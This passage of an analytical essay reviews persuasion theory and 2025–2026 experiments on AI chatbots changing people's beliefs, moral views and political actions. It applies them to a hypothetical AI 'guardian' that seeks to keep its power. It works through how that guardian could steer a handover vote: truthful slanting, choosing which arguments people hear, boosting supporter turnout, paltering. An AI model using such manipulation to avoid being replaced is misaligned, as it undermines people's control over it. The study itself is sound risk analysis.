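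Such a persuader can't get people to believe anything at all. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe Pat, who thinks that 20 per cent of managed funds are good and will invest in a fund if the probability that it is good reaches 50 per cent. He believes, correctly, that 75 per cent of good funds and 25 per cent of bad ones had high returns last year. Out of 100 funds, 15 good ones and 20 bad ones would then have high returns, so a fund with high returns has a 43 per cent chance of being good, which is too low for Pat to invest.

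To persuade Pat, a broker must offer an explanation that fits the evidence at least as well as Pat's own view, under which high returns are 35 per cent likely. Pat would reject the claim that only good funds ever have high returns, because high returns would then occur in only 20 per cent of funds. The broker could instead say that all good funds and just under 19 per cent of bad ones have high returns. Pat's estimate that the fund is good then rises to 0.20 / 0.35, or 57 per cent, and he invests. In general, the persuader can raise a belief at most to its starting value divided by the probability of the evidence under the listener's own view. This limit is higher when the evidence was less expected, so people are easiest to persuade about things that surprised them.

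The averaging limit no longer protects Pat, because it holds only if the listener decides in advance what each result would mean, and here the broker supplies the meaning after seeing the result. If the fund had low returns, which Pat considers 65 per cent likely, a broker with a suitable story could raise his estimate to 0.20 / 0.65, or 31 per cent. Averaged over both possible results, his belief would be 40 per cent, double the 20 per cent he started with.

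The guarantee of no harm fails for the same reason. Pat invests in all 35 funds with high returns, 20 of which are bad. By his own requirement of even odds, he would have done better to ignore the broker. Schwartzstein and Sunderam do not conclude that interpretation always harms people. A patient who can't read a test result usually gains from a doctor's explanation, even a slightly slanted one.

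Suppose human agencies have passed three yearly drills and then failed two. The guardian tells voters: "If something changed after the third drill, your agencies have a 25 per cent chance of passing the next one. Such a change makes the record five times as likely as a constant chance does." Both sentences are true on the investor's starting assumption. With a constant chance, the estimate would be 57 per cent. If the guardian knew that nothing had changed, a rule against false impressions would forbid the speech. If nobody knows whether anything changed, the speech breaks no truth rule.

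A more careful voter could protect herself by listing the possible explanations before she looked at the record. Suppose she gave half her confidence to a constant chance and divided the rest equally among the four possible turning points. She would put the chance of passing at about 40 per cent, and the averaging limit would apply to her again. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people can't do this. Their listeners don't come up with their own explanations, discount those from biased speakers, or allow for the speaker having seen the data first. They report that their main results hold when listeners are more suspicious or average over the explanations they hear. A real voter would probably fall between the careful voter and these listeners, and a superhuman guardian could think of explanations missing from her list.

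New data can expose a bad interpretation. In *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins picked out eleven companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for fifteen years and argued that they had made a lasting leap in performance. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that such a leap was eight times as likely as a constant average return to produce the data Collins had. Over nearly twenty more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the leap was 25 per cent less likely than the constant return to produce the data. Voters deciding on the handover would not have twenty years to wait for new data.

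### Language models in these roles

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned the prosecutor's problem into a test for AI. They had one language model try to move another towards claims from human debates by choosing what information to reveal. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive and adapted what they disclosed in ways that matched the theory. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, made a small model with three billion parameters nearly as persuasive as much larger ones. Its skill carried over to listeners it had not trained against.

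The listeners in those tests were also language models, which may not react as people do. Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and the reviewers mostly found the listener's changes of belief reasonable. But Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that ordinary language models imitate human listeners poorly. They built a simulated listener that keeps a network of linked beliefs and revises it after each message by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. An AI judge scored its conversations at 81 out of 100 for human likeness, against 80 for real people and about 64 for ordinary models.

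Their human data are also hard to reconcile with the averaging limit. The AI persuader always argued against the participant's initial leaning, and people on average moved toward its position. A careful listener who knew it would do this would not expect to move in either direction. Perhaps the participants were not so careful. But some of the claims were about what to do, such as whether a participant should leave a job for a less stressful one. In those cases, the conversation may have changed what people cared about.

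Cheng and You's test scores the listener's final stance by how well it matches a "true state", even though many of the claims are about controversial topics. This scoring makes sense if every such claim has a correct answer and the listener is trying to find it. But the facts and shared standards do not determine a correct answer to an open question.

### When an argument changes the weights

Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let the speaker affect the listener's payoffs, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam also keep the listener's preferences fixed. We can see how much this assumption matters by returning to the voter's *w*, the extra risk she would accept to end her dependence on the guardian. She votes to extend its term if *w* is below 2.

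She might regard her *w* as something to discover, such as the figure she would settle on after long reflection. An argument is then evidence about that figure, so the averaging limit applies. If she sees a 30 per cent chance that the figure is below 2, and will vote for the extension once that chance reaches 50 per cent, the guardian can win her vote at most 60 per cent of the time. To reason this way, though, she needs a rough estimate of how likely she would be to find each argument convincing if her considered *w* were high, and if it were low, which few people could give.

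The argument might instead change *w* itself. Suppose a speech about safety lowers *w* from 3 to 1. The mathematics allows the guardian to do this to every voter it talks to, because values can move in a predictable direction without any inconsistency. For example, someone who expects to acquire a taste for olives has no reason to enjoy them today. But when beliefs move predictably, it is a sign of bad reasoning, since someone who expects to be convinced tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe already has a reason to doubt it.

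The remaining limit is the range of admissible weightings, but that range includes values on both sides of 2, so it doesn't prevent steering from changing the outcome of the vote.

Unravelling does not help voters much either. They could infer the missing number of pathogen plots because it had to lie between zero and forty, and everyone knew which end the guardian would rather hide. When the guardian leaves out the case for self-government, voters can guess that the case is inconvenient, but they have no worst possible *w* to assume. *Verification Required* (2026), which introduces a test of how language models communicate when they can prove only some claims, repeats the standard result that claims nobody can check may become uninformative as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. A careful voter can therefore ignore a bare "you ought to extend my term", but an argument is harder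 to dismiss because she can inspect it herself and may find it persuasive.

The guarantee of no harm fails too. With a *w* of 3, the voter counts twenty years of dependence as a loss of 3 points and the lower risk as a gain of 2, so the extension leaves her worse off by 1. With a *w* of 1, it leaves her better off by 1. She was as free to ignore the speech as the judge was to ignore the investigation, but unlike the judge, she used a different standard afterward.

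Picking one of the two standards does not solve the problem. Under the old standard, anyone talked out of a prejudice was harmed by the person who persuaded them. The new one makes any persuasion that works well enough harmless, including brainwashing that leaves its victims content.

### Using higher-order values as the standard

A defender of the guarantee can reply that people also have values about their values. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt popularized this idea in 1971 with examples such as an addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't. A voter may likewise care how she comes to weigh safety against self-government. If those higher-order values stay the same while her *w* changes, they can serve as the fixed standard. The guardian then harms her if it changes her *w* in a way she would have rejected beforehand, had she known how it chose its arguments.

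This works well for some voters, such as one who does not want an interested party to choose which arguments she hears. Suppose she learns that the guardian had also prepared a speech for self-government, which would have raised her *w* to 4, but gave the safety speech because it wanted to stay. She rejects the change and can say what was wrong with it, even though every sentence she heard was true.

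Another voter wants only to follow good arguments wherever they lead. He would endorse the change to 1 after the safety speech, and would have endorsed the change to 4 after the other speech. The guardian decided which way he voted, but he has no ground for complaint under his higher-order values. Many thoughtful people probably resemble him, since most of us admire openness to argument.

Higher-order values can change as well. The guardian could truthfully tell the first voter that patients listen to surgeons who earn money by operating, and that refusing to hear experts with a stake in the outcome would leave her badly informed. If this persuades her, she no longer objects to the guardian's choice of speech. She could call that change a harm only if she also had a value about how her higher-order values should change, and few people do.

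Voters could write down their higher-order values before the campaign and judge it by those. That would stop the guardian from talking them out of those values, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. By this test, a man in 1750 who believed he should never let argument override tradition would have had to count being persuaded to support the abolition of slavery as a harm.

The open-minded voter could instead adopt a stricter standard, under which his *w* must not depend on which speech he hears first. He has good reason to trust a figure he would settle on in either order. But if he would settle on 1 in one order and 4 in the other, neither figure meets the standard, and he has to vote without one that does.

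## Checking the theory against experiments that argue both sides

A speech that changes how much risk a voter would accept can change her vote, but we cannot learn from theory how often real arguments do this. Several experiments published in 2026 give some idea. In most of them, an AI argued for opposite answers to the same kind of value question, and researchers measured how much people's views changed.

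### Arguing from duties and from consequences

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from duties, which forbid some acts however much good they would do, and the other argued from consequences, favouring whatever did the most good overall. 124 people judged the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. They first answered alone, and a week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, before answering. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

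Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be following a duty, or may simply not care much about the numbers. To separate these motives, the researchers used a method developed by the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a larger benefit, so duties and consequences conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both count against the act. Let *C* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the two conflict, and *A* the share she rejects when they agree. Her scores are:

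consequences = *A* − *C*

duties = *C* / (1 − consequences)

A person who rejects nine of the ten acts when consequences and duties agree, and six of the ten when they conflict, scores 0.3 for consequences and 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86, for duties. The table gives the experiment's average scores converted to standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.

| Chatbot argued from | Score | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
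|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Duties | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Consequences | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Duties | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Consequences | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised people's scores for its own principle by more than 0.8 standard deviations and did not significantly change their scores for the other principle. After two weeks, 72 per cent of the increase remained for duties and 81 per cent for consequences. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. That may be right, but some people may just have remembered their answers, because the final test repeated the dilemmas they had discussed.

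A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the effect spread to public policies, which the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, people rated how willing they were to vote for eleven policies, including abortion rights, the death penalty, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and the torture of terrorists. The researchers then estimated how much the change in moral scores had altered these ratings, compared with a group that had no chatbot. By strengthening people's sense of duty, the duties chatbot made them less willing to vote for each policy, by between a fifth and a half of a point on a seven-point scale. The consequences chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any of them.

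Lyu and colleagues had predicted both results. They reasoned that people who think about duties become wary of endorsing anything that might be wrong, which favours existing policy, while people who think about consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be. The estimates assume that nothing else about the conversations affected the ratings. This may be false, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not the moral scores.

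If the result holds, a guardian could influence the handover vote without discussing it. An extension would change the treaty, so years of conversation about duties would tend to favour handing back on time. A guardian that wanted to stay would do better to talk about consequences. Such talk had no consistent effect on policy views in the experiment, but in the handover vote everyone accepts the same forecasts, so people who care more about preventing deaths would know which option serves that aim. A truth-only rule that covered just the campaign would not apply to these conversations.

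### Moving the same people in both directions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) moved people towards both harsher and milder judgements. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). Participants discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot for five minutes each. For the other four, they chatted with a different bot about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

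The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone rated an act above 5 and for a stricter view if they rated it below 5. Its instructions come close to describing truthful steering. It was told to make people stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the obligations of the wrongdoer's role, and more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure and the chance of repairing the damage. It was also told never to say which way it was trying to move them.

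When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Many people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others.

The claim that these changes last is less secure than the paper's title suggests. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using acts that participants had not discussed. Ratings of those acts hardly changed during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. But two weeks later, the ones that had started above 5 had fallen without any persuasion, so some of the lasting leniency would probably have appeared anyway. The researchers also think participants did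 not notice the persuasion, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but nobody asked them directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of the trolley problem on 130 people in Japan. In the switch version, pulling a switch diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each person answered, read aloud a counterargument written by ChatGPT, and answered again. The second time, 32 per cent changed sides in the switch version and 37 per cent in the footbridge version.

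ChatGPT argued against each person's initial view, so some of these reversals cancelled out. A guardian could argue for one side only. At first, 65 per cent of people approved of pulling the switch and 27 per cent approved of pushing the man. If people on either side were equally likely to change their minds, an AI that argued only against pulling the switch would reverse the majority by cutting approval to 44 per cent, and one that argued only for pushing the man would reverse the majority by raising approval to 54 per cent.

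The real effects might be smaller than the measured ones. Every participant received a counterargument, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answer just from being asked twice. An experimenter also reminded people of their first answer before showing them the counterargument, which may have pressured some of them to change their answer.

### Whether people follow the arguments or defer

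These results support premise 3 of the argument from open questions, that the case people hear affects what they choose, but they do not show why. People may have weighed the arguments, in which case they can change their minds again when they hear better ones. Or they may have deferred, accepting a recommendation because of who gave it or because it sounded reasonable, and then more arguments may make little difference to them.

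Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to tell the two apart with everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read either selfish or unselfish advice about six such dilemmas. The two kinds of advice produced answers about 13 points apart on a 100-point scale. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT and others from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants trusted the philosopher more, but the advice was equally persuasive from either source.

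In a second study, 490 people tried out an AI adviser before it gave them advice on a dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the AI to give useless advice. For example, it told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version as much less trustworthy than the sensible one, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them about as much as the same advice from the sensible version.

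The third study gave 663 people a selfish recommendation, such as selling the laptop to the higher bidder, and varied the reasons for it. One group read good reasons, another read absurd reasons, including a claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated, and a third read only a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

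Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with advice that seems good enough and resist only when something is obviously wrong with it. They cite a separate experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma was also equally persuasive with or without a justification.

Reasons may still have had a small effect. The combined averages for the two groups imply that people who read good reasons moved by about 10 points, and the study might not have detected a real difference of 3 points. The dilemmas also gave people little to learn, since everybody knows that $300 is more than $200, but an argument about the handover could raise considerations voters had never thought of.

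Tamura and colleagues suggest that their participants judged the counterarguments on their content. Participants who trusted AI more were no more likely to change sides, but on the switch dilemma, those who had been less sure of their first answer were more likely to. This is weak evidence against deference, because trust also made no difference in the study by Landes and colleagues, whose participants seem to have deferred. The policy ratings collected by Lyu and colleagues are somewhat better evidence. The duties chatbot did not discuss any of the eleven policies, so people had no recommendation on them to defer to. They may still have applied its advice on related dilemmas to the policies, since the standard set of dilemmas for this method includes some about abortion and torture.

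If voters do defer, a truth-only rule has few claims to check. The only factual claim in "I recommend that you extend my term" is that the guardian recommends it. A ban on false statements would remove absurd reasons like the sentient laptop, which were the only reasons that put people off. A ban on any unqualified "ought" might help more, if it also covered recommendations. But none of these experiments tested whether people also defer to a conditional, such as "if you care most about safety, these forecasts favour extending my term".

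### Hidden and open persuasion about basic income

In all these experiments, people had agreed to consider a moral question. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people who were using it for something else. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

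For eight weeks, one group used an assistant that secretly argued about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It argued against the policy with supporters and for it with opponents. Its instructions allowed one or two sentences on the subject per conversation, and only where they fit naturally. The other groups used an ordinary assistant, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

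Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point in the direction the assistant argued, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention of basic income. The assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even for people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical hidden conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People in the hidden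 group also found the assistant more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This result offers limited protection against a guardian. A rule against false impressions would probably forbid a hidden campaign anyway, because the users think they are talking to an ordinary assistant, but it would allow open conversation, which was about ten times as effective. People in the open conversation saw clearly that the AI was trying to persuade them, and it still persuaded many of them.

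### Persuading people to act

The result of a vote depends on who turns out as well as what people think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The systems argued for one side only and had instructions to hide their aim. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

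The methods that changed the most minds differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition and increased signing mostly among those who did. Across fifteen versions of the AI's instructions and model in the first study, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05, but with so few versions, the true correlation could be as high as 0.5.

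A guardian could therefore win by encouraging people who already agree with it to vote. Suppose 45 per cent of adults want to extend its term, 55 per cent want to end it, and 60 per cent of each group votes. The extension loses, with 27 per cent of adults voting for it and 33 per cent against. If the guardian raises turnout among its supporters to 74 per cent, the extension narrowly wins even though nobody has changed their mind. An increase of 14 points may be unrealistic, since voting takes more effort than signing a petition online, but the guardian could try for it without saying anything false.

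### How many conversations make a majority

Changing minds could also be enough. Suppose 45 per cent of voters favour the extension, everyone votes, and one open conversation raises support by 21 percentage points among the people who have it. If the guardian talks to a share *s* of the electorate, support for the extension is:

45 + 21*s*

This passes 50 once *s* exceeds 5/21, or about 24 per cent. On these assumptions, the guardian could turn a clear defeat into a majority by talking to about a quarter of the electorate.

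The assumptions favour the guardian. In the basic income experiment, the AI argued against each person's existing view, so the 21 points apply to people who started on the other side or in the middle. The guardian can gain votes only from the 55 per cent who do not support the extension. If it can identify them, it still needs to talk to 24 per cent of the electorate, which is 43 per cent of that group. If it talks to voters at random, it needs to reach 43 per cent of the whole electorate.

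The open conversation also moved supporters of basic income further than opponents, by 0.42 standard deviations compared with 0.22. If opponents of the extension are equally hard to move, and percentage points shrink in the same proportion, each conversation would add about 13 points instead of 21. The guardian would then have to talk to 71 per cent of voters, chosen at random. But nobody knows whether opponents of an extension would behave like opponents of basic income.

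The 21 points also depend on Velez and colleagues' choice to count neutral answers as votes against basic income. A supporter who moved one step to neutral counted as a lost vote, while a firm opponent had to move past neutral to count as a gain. In a real election, many neutral people would not vote.

The effect may fade before the vote. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey to measure this but cancelled it after seeing how small the hidden campaign's effect was. In an earlier test on the same platform, the assistant defended social media's effects on mental health and moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, but only 0.03 remained about nine weeks later. If the 21 points faded as quickly, about 3 would be left, and the guardian would lose even if it had talked to everybody. It would do better to campaign in the last two weeks before the vote, since most of the change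 in moral scores lasted that long.

Finally, the experiment had no opposing campaign. Suppose opponents of the extension talk to as many voters as the guardian and are equally persuasive. Even if both sides talk to every voter, the guardian gains about 11.6 points from non-supporters and loses about 9.5 from its own supporters. Its net gain of about 2 points isn't enough to win.

| Assumption | Share of voters the guardian must talk to |
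|---|---|
| Every conversation adds 21 points | 24% |
| Only non-supporters move, and it talks to voters at random | 43% |
| The same, but each non-supporter it talks to adds only 13 points | 71% |
| The 21 points fade to 3 before the vote | It loses at any share |
| Opponents are equally persuasive and reach as many voters | It loses at any share |

So the guardian's chances depend mainly on whether it can talk to more people than its opponents can, or argue better. It would probably find listeners more easily than today's chatbots do. Velez and colleagues cite an estimate by Anthropic that users asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A vote on who should hold the world's most powerful system would attract far more interest. It would also give people firmer opinions than they have about basic income, which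 the researchers chose partly because few Americans have settled views on it.

### What the results can tell us about a guardian

Today's AI systems already out-persuade expert humans in laboratory tests, but none of these experiments shows how much further a superhuman persuader could go. Most of the open conversations lasted a few minutes, whereas a guardian could talk to the same voters for years and search a much larger stock of arguments for the ones that suited each of them. Short tests of weaker systems cannot determine whether people are much easier to persuade than these results suggest, or whether there is a limit to how far any argument can move them.

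The guardian's decades of accurate warnings may help it less than one would expect. In the study with the useless adviser, a bad record did not make later advice less persuasive, so a good record may not make it more persuasive. But the laptop dilemma was minor, and voters might look harder at an adviser's record before trusting it on the handover. They would also know that the guardian had a stake in the result, whereas ChatGPT had nothing to gain from the sale of the laptop and people had no reason to think it did.

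The experiments also can't show that the questions were open. At first, most people thought the seller should keep the promise to the uncle, and the selfish advice weakened that view. The AI may have talked people out of the right answer.

The researchers also did not hold their AIs to a truth-only rule. Lyu and colleagues checked that their chatbots argued from the right principles, which is different from checking that everything they said was true. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to admit when facts were uncertain, but also to hide its purpose. The secret instructions used by Velez and colleagues covered when and how to bring up basic income, and did not mention accuracy. Even the "good reasons" for selling the laptop to a stranger included an assurance that the uncle would probably understand. The AI had no evidence for this, so a rule against overconfidence would forbid it.

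The moral dilemmas are closest to the conditions of the handover vote because the story fixes the main facts. A counterargument can't change how many people are on the track, so an AI has to work mainly by changing how participants weigh those lives. The bare recommendation to sell the laptop for more money contained no false claim and still persuaded people, so at least some of this influence would remain under a truth-only rule. The 21-point shift is harder to interpret because an AI arguing about basic income can make many claims about costs, jobs and prices, and some of the shift may have come from false ones.

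## Measuring what a truth requirement costs a persuader

Researchers can measure how much of an AI's influence depends on false claims by having it argue for the same conclusion with and without permission to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far, using conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

### Promoting conspiracy theories truthfully

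Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then talked for about five minutes with a chatbot, which argued for the theory with half of them and against it with the other half. Afterwards they rated the theory again.

The researchers ran the experiment with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 800 to 1,100 Americans. The first was the standard model, and the second had extra training that removed its safeguards. Both were explicitly allowed to invent evidence. The third was the standard model instructed to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI fact-checker scored the claims.

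| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting a theory | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 26.5% | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard, free to lie | 22.8% | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

Chatbots that were free to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Instructing them to be truthful reduced the effect of their promotion by more than 60 per cent but made no statistically detectable difference to their debunking.

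Part of the fall in persuasion came from the chatbot changing sides. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it should have promoted a theory, the truthful chatbot did not try to. It often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. In the others, it raised belief by just under 8 points, which was 64 per cent of the standard version's effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the fall in persuasion largely to the changes of side, but on these figures weaker arguments account for more than half of it. A guardian that wanted to stay would be unlikely to drift into arguing for its own departure, so the 64 per cent is probably the better guide to how much of its influence would survive when the facts were against it.

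The researchers did not preregister the truthful version of the experiment separately, and they recruited a separate group of people for it. Its participants were about eleven years younger on average than those who talked to the standard chatbot. But if they had been harder to persuade in general, debunking should have worked less well on them too.

In a later study, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three raised belief: Claude Opus 4.6 by 23 points, with 41 per cent of its claims false; Grok 4 by 21 points, with 82 per cent false; and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points, with 89 per cent false. Of these three, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give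 no sign that an AI's persuasiveness comes from lying.

### Paltering and correction

The fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories false, yet the truthful chatbot still made people more likely to believe them. It mostly did so by paltering, which could mean stressing suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting true claims side by side so that they implied something false. The chatbot's few false claims do not explain the remaining effect, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims. Earlier research cited in *JANUS* (2026) shows that people palter too.

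A rule against false impressions would forbid this. Nobody has measured how much persuasion would survive such a rule, but very little should survive when the advocate is promoting a false conspiracy theory, because the conclusion is itself a false factual belief. The guardian's case for putting safety first does not end in such a belief, so the stricter rule would weaken it much less.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. Before they left, people who had talked to a promoting chatbot read a notice that it had probably misled them. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points among people who had talked to the version without safeguards and by 15 among those who had used the standard one. Both groups ended up believing the theories less than they had at the start. One participant's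 confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the conversation with the promoting chatbot, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction.

In the study with newer models, people who had heard a theory debunked also had a correcting conversation, and the debunking effect survived it, so the second chatbot did not succeed merely because it spoke last. However, the corrections came within minutes, and a belief held for months may be harder to change.

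If the guardian gave a truthful speech for safety, a corrector would have no false claim to rebut and no grounds for notifying voters that the guardian had misled them. The corrector could argue for self-government, but that would be a second attempt at persuasion, and a voter might simply agree with whichever speaker she heard last.

### From conspiracy theories to open questions

The best measure of a speaker's power to steer is the swing, the difference between where people end up after hearing one case and after hearing the opposite case. The standard chatbot could produce a swing of about 25 points when free to lie and about 16 when it had to be truthful. About four fifths of the drop came from promoting theories, because the chatbot had to defend ones that were mostly false.

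On an open question, true statements support more than one answer, so advocates on each side are in much the same position as the debunker, who was almost as persuasive when required to be truthful. A truth requirement should therefore reduce persuasion less than it did for conspiracy theories, and most of the swing should remain. This is an inference, and no published experiment seems to test it directly on policy or moral questions.

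Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closest to measuring how much a truth requirement reduces persuasiveness. In their three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed 707 political issues with AI systems that tried to persuade them. The researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and compared it with the same model told to use facts and evidence. The version told to fabricate was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. This result would be expected if sticking to the truth barely reduces persuasiveness on policy questions. But the two versions were almost equally truthful, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

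Other experiments had no comparison of this kind. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that the effects reached double digits on a 100-point scale, and say the chatbots in this research were instructed to remain factual. But the prompts for the ballot measure contain no such instruction. Only the control group's chatbot, which argued that cats are better than dogs, was told to avoid false statements.

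In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to argue people out of economic misconceptions without fabricating evidence or deceiving them. The instruction was a truth rule, but it applied to every conversation, and the researchers treated economists' consensus as the right answer.

### Facts as the main source of persuasion

Lies may add little because persuasion by current AI systems depends mostly on how much information they provide. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned their models one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting many facts and evidence. Models told to present facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more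 persuasion.

Forbidding a chatbot to use facts can make it less persuasive. In the Canadian election of 2025, Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot campaigning for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points. A version that had to avoid facts and reasoned argument raised it by 2.5 points. The fact-free chatbots used metaphors instead, such as comparing a candidate to a ship's captain or a gardener. The study found no statistically detectable difference between chatbots with and without facts in voting intentions for Poilievre's rival Mark Carney, or in a similar experiment in Poland.

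In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of persuasion one at a time from chatbot conversations that debunked conspiracy theories. The ordinary chatbot reduced belief by 10.9 points, and one that could not use evidence or reasoning reduced it by 3.8. A chatbot instructed to inform people without trying to persuade them reduced it by 11.6. When the truth supports a speaker's position, the speaker seems to lose very little persuasiveness by only providing information.

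AI systems become less accurate when they try to use more facts. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, its share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. David Rand, who worked on several of these studies, told Science News that lies are no more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). He thinks a persuader that needs a huge number of facts will eventually "run out of good ones" and add worse ones.

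If Rand is right, a persuader bound by a truth rule loses only the false claims that it cannot replace with true ones. Someone arguing that astronauts never reached the Moon will soon run out of true claims. A guardian with decades of worldwide records might never run out when arguing about a question with true points on several sides.

The same evidence also gives a reason to doubt that a guardian could steer people far on values. Everybody in the handover vote already accepts the forecasts, so the guardian cannot win votes by reporting them. One of the eight strategies was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. It worked significantly less well than the plain instruction to persuade. If talk about values is generally less persuasive than new information, the guardian would have less influence over this vote than the effects on ordinary policy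 issues suggest.

It would probably not vanish, though. Moral reframing appeals to the values a listener already holds, whereas the guardian could argue that the listener should weigh her values differently. Even with forecasts agreed, the guardian could mention many other facts, such as how earlier societies fared when they kept or gave up emergency powers. Chatbots have also shifted people's judgements of moral dilemmas in which the story fixed the main facts.

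### Slowing the AI down

If the number of claims matters so much, an AI that can make only a few should lose much of its advantage over people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten British policy issues in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and could earn cash bonuses, but the AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

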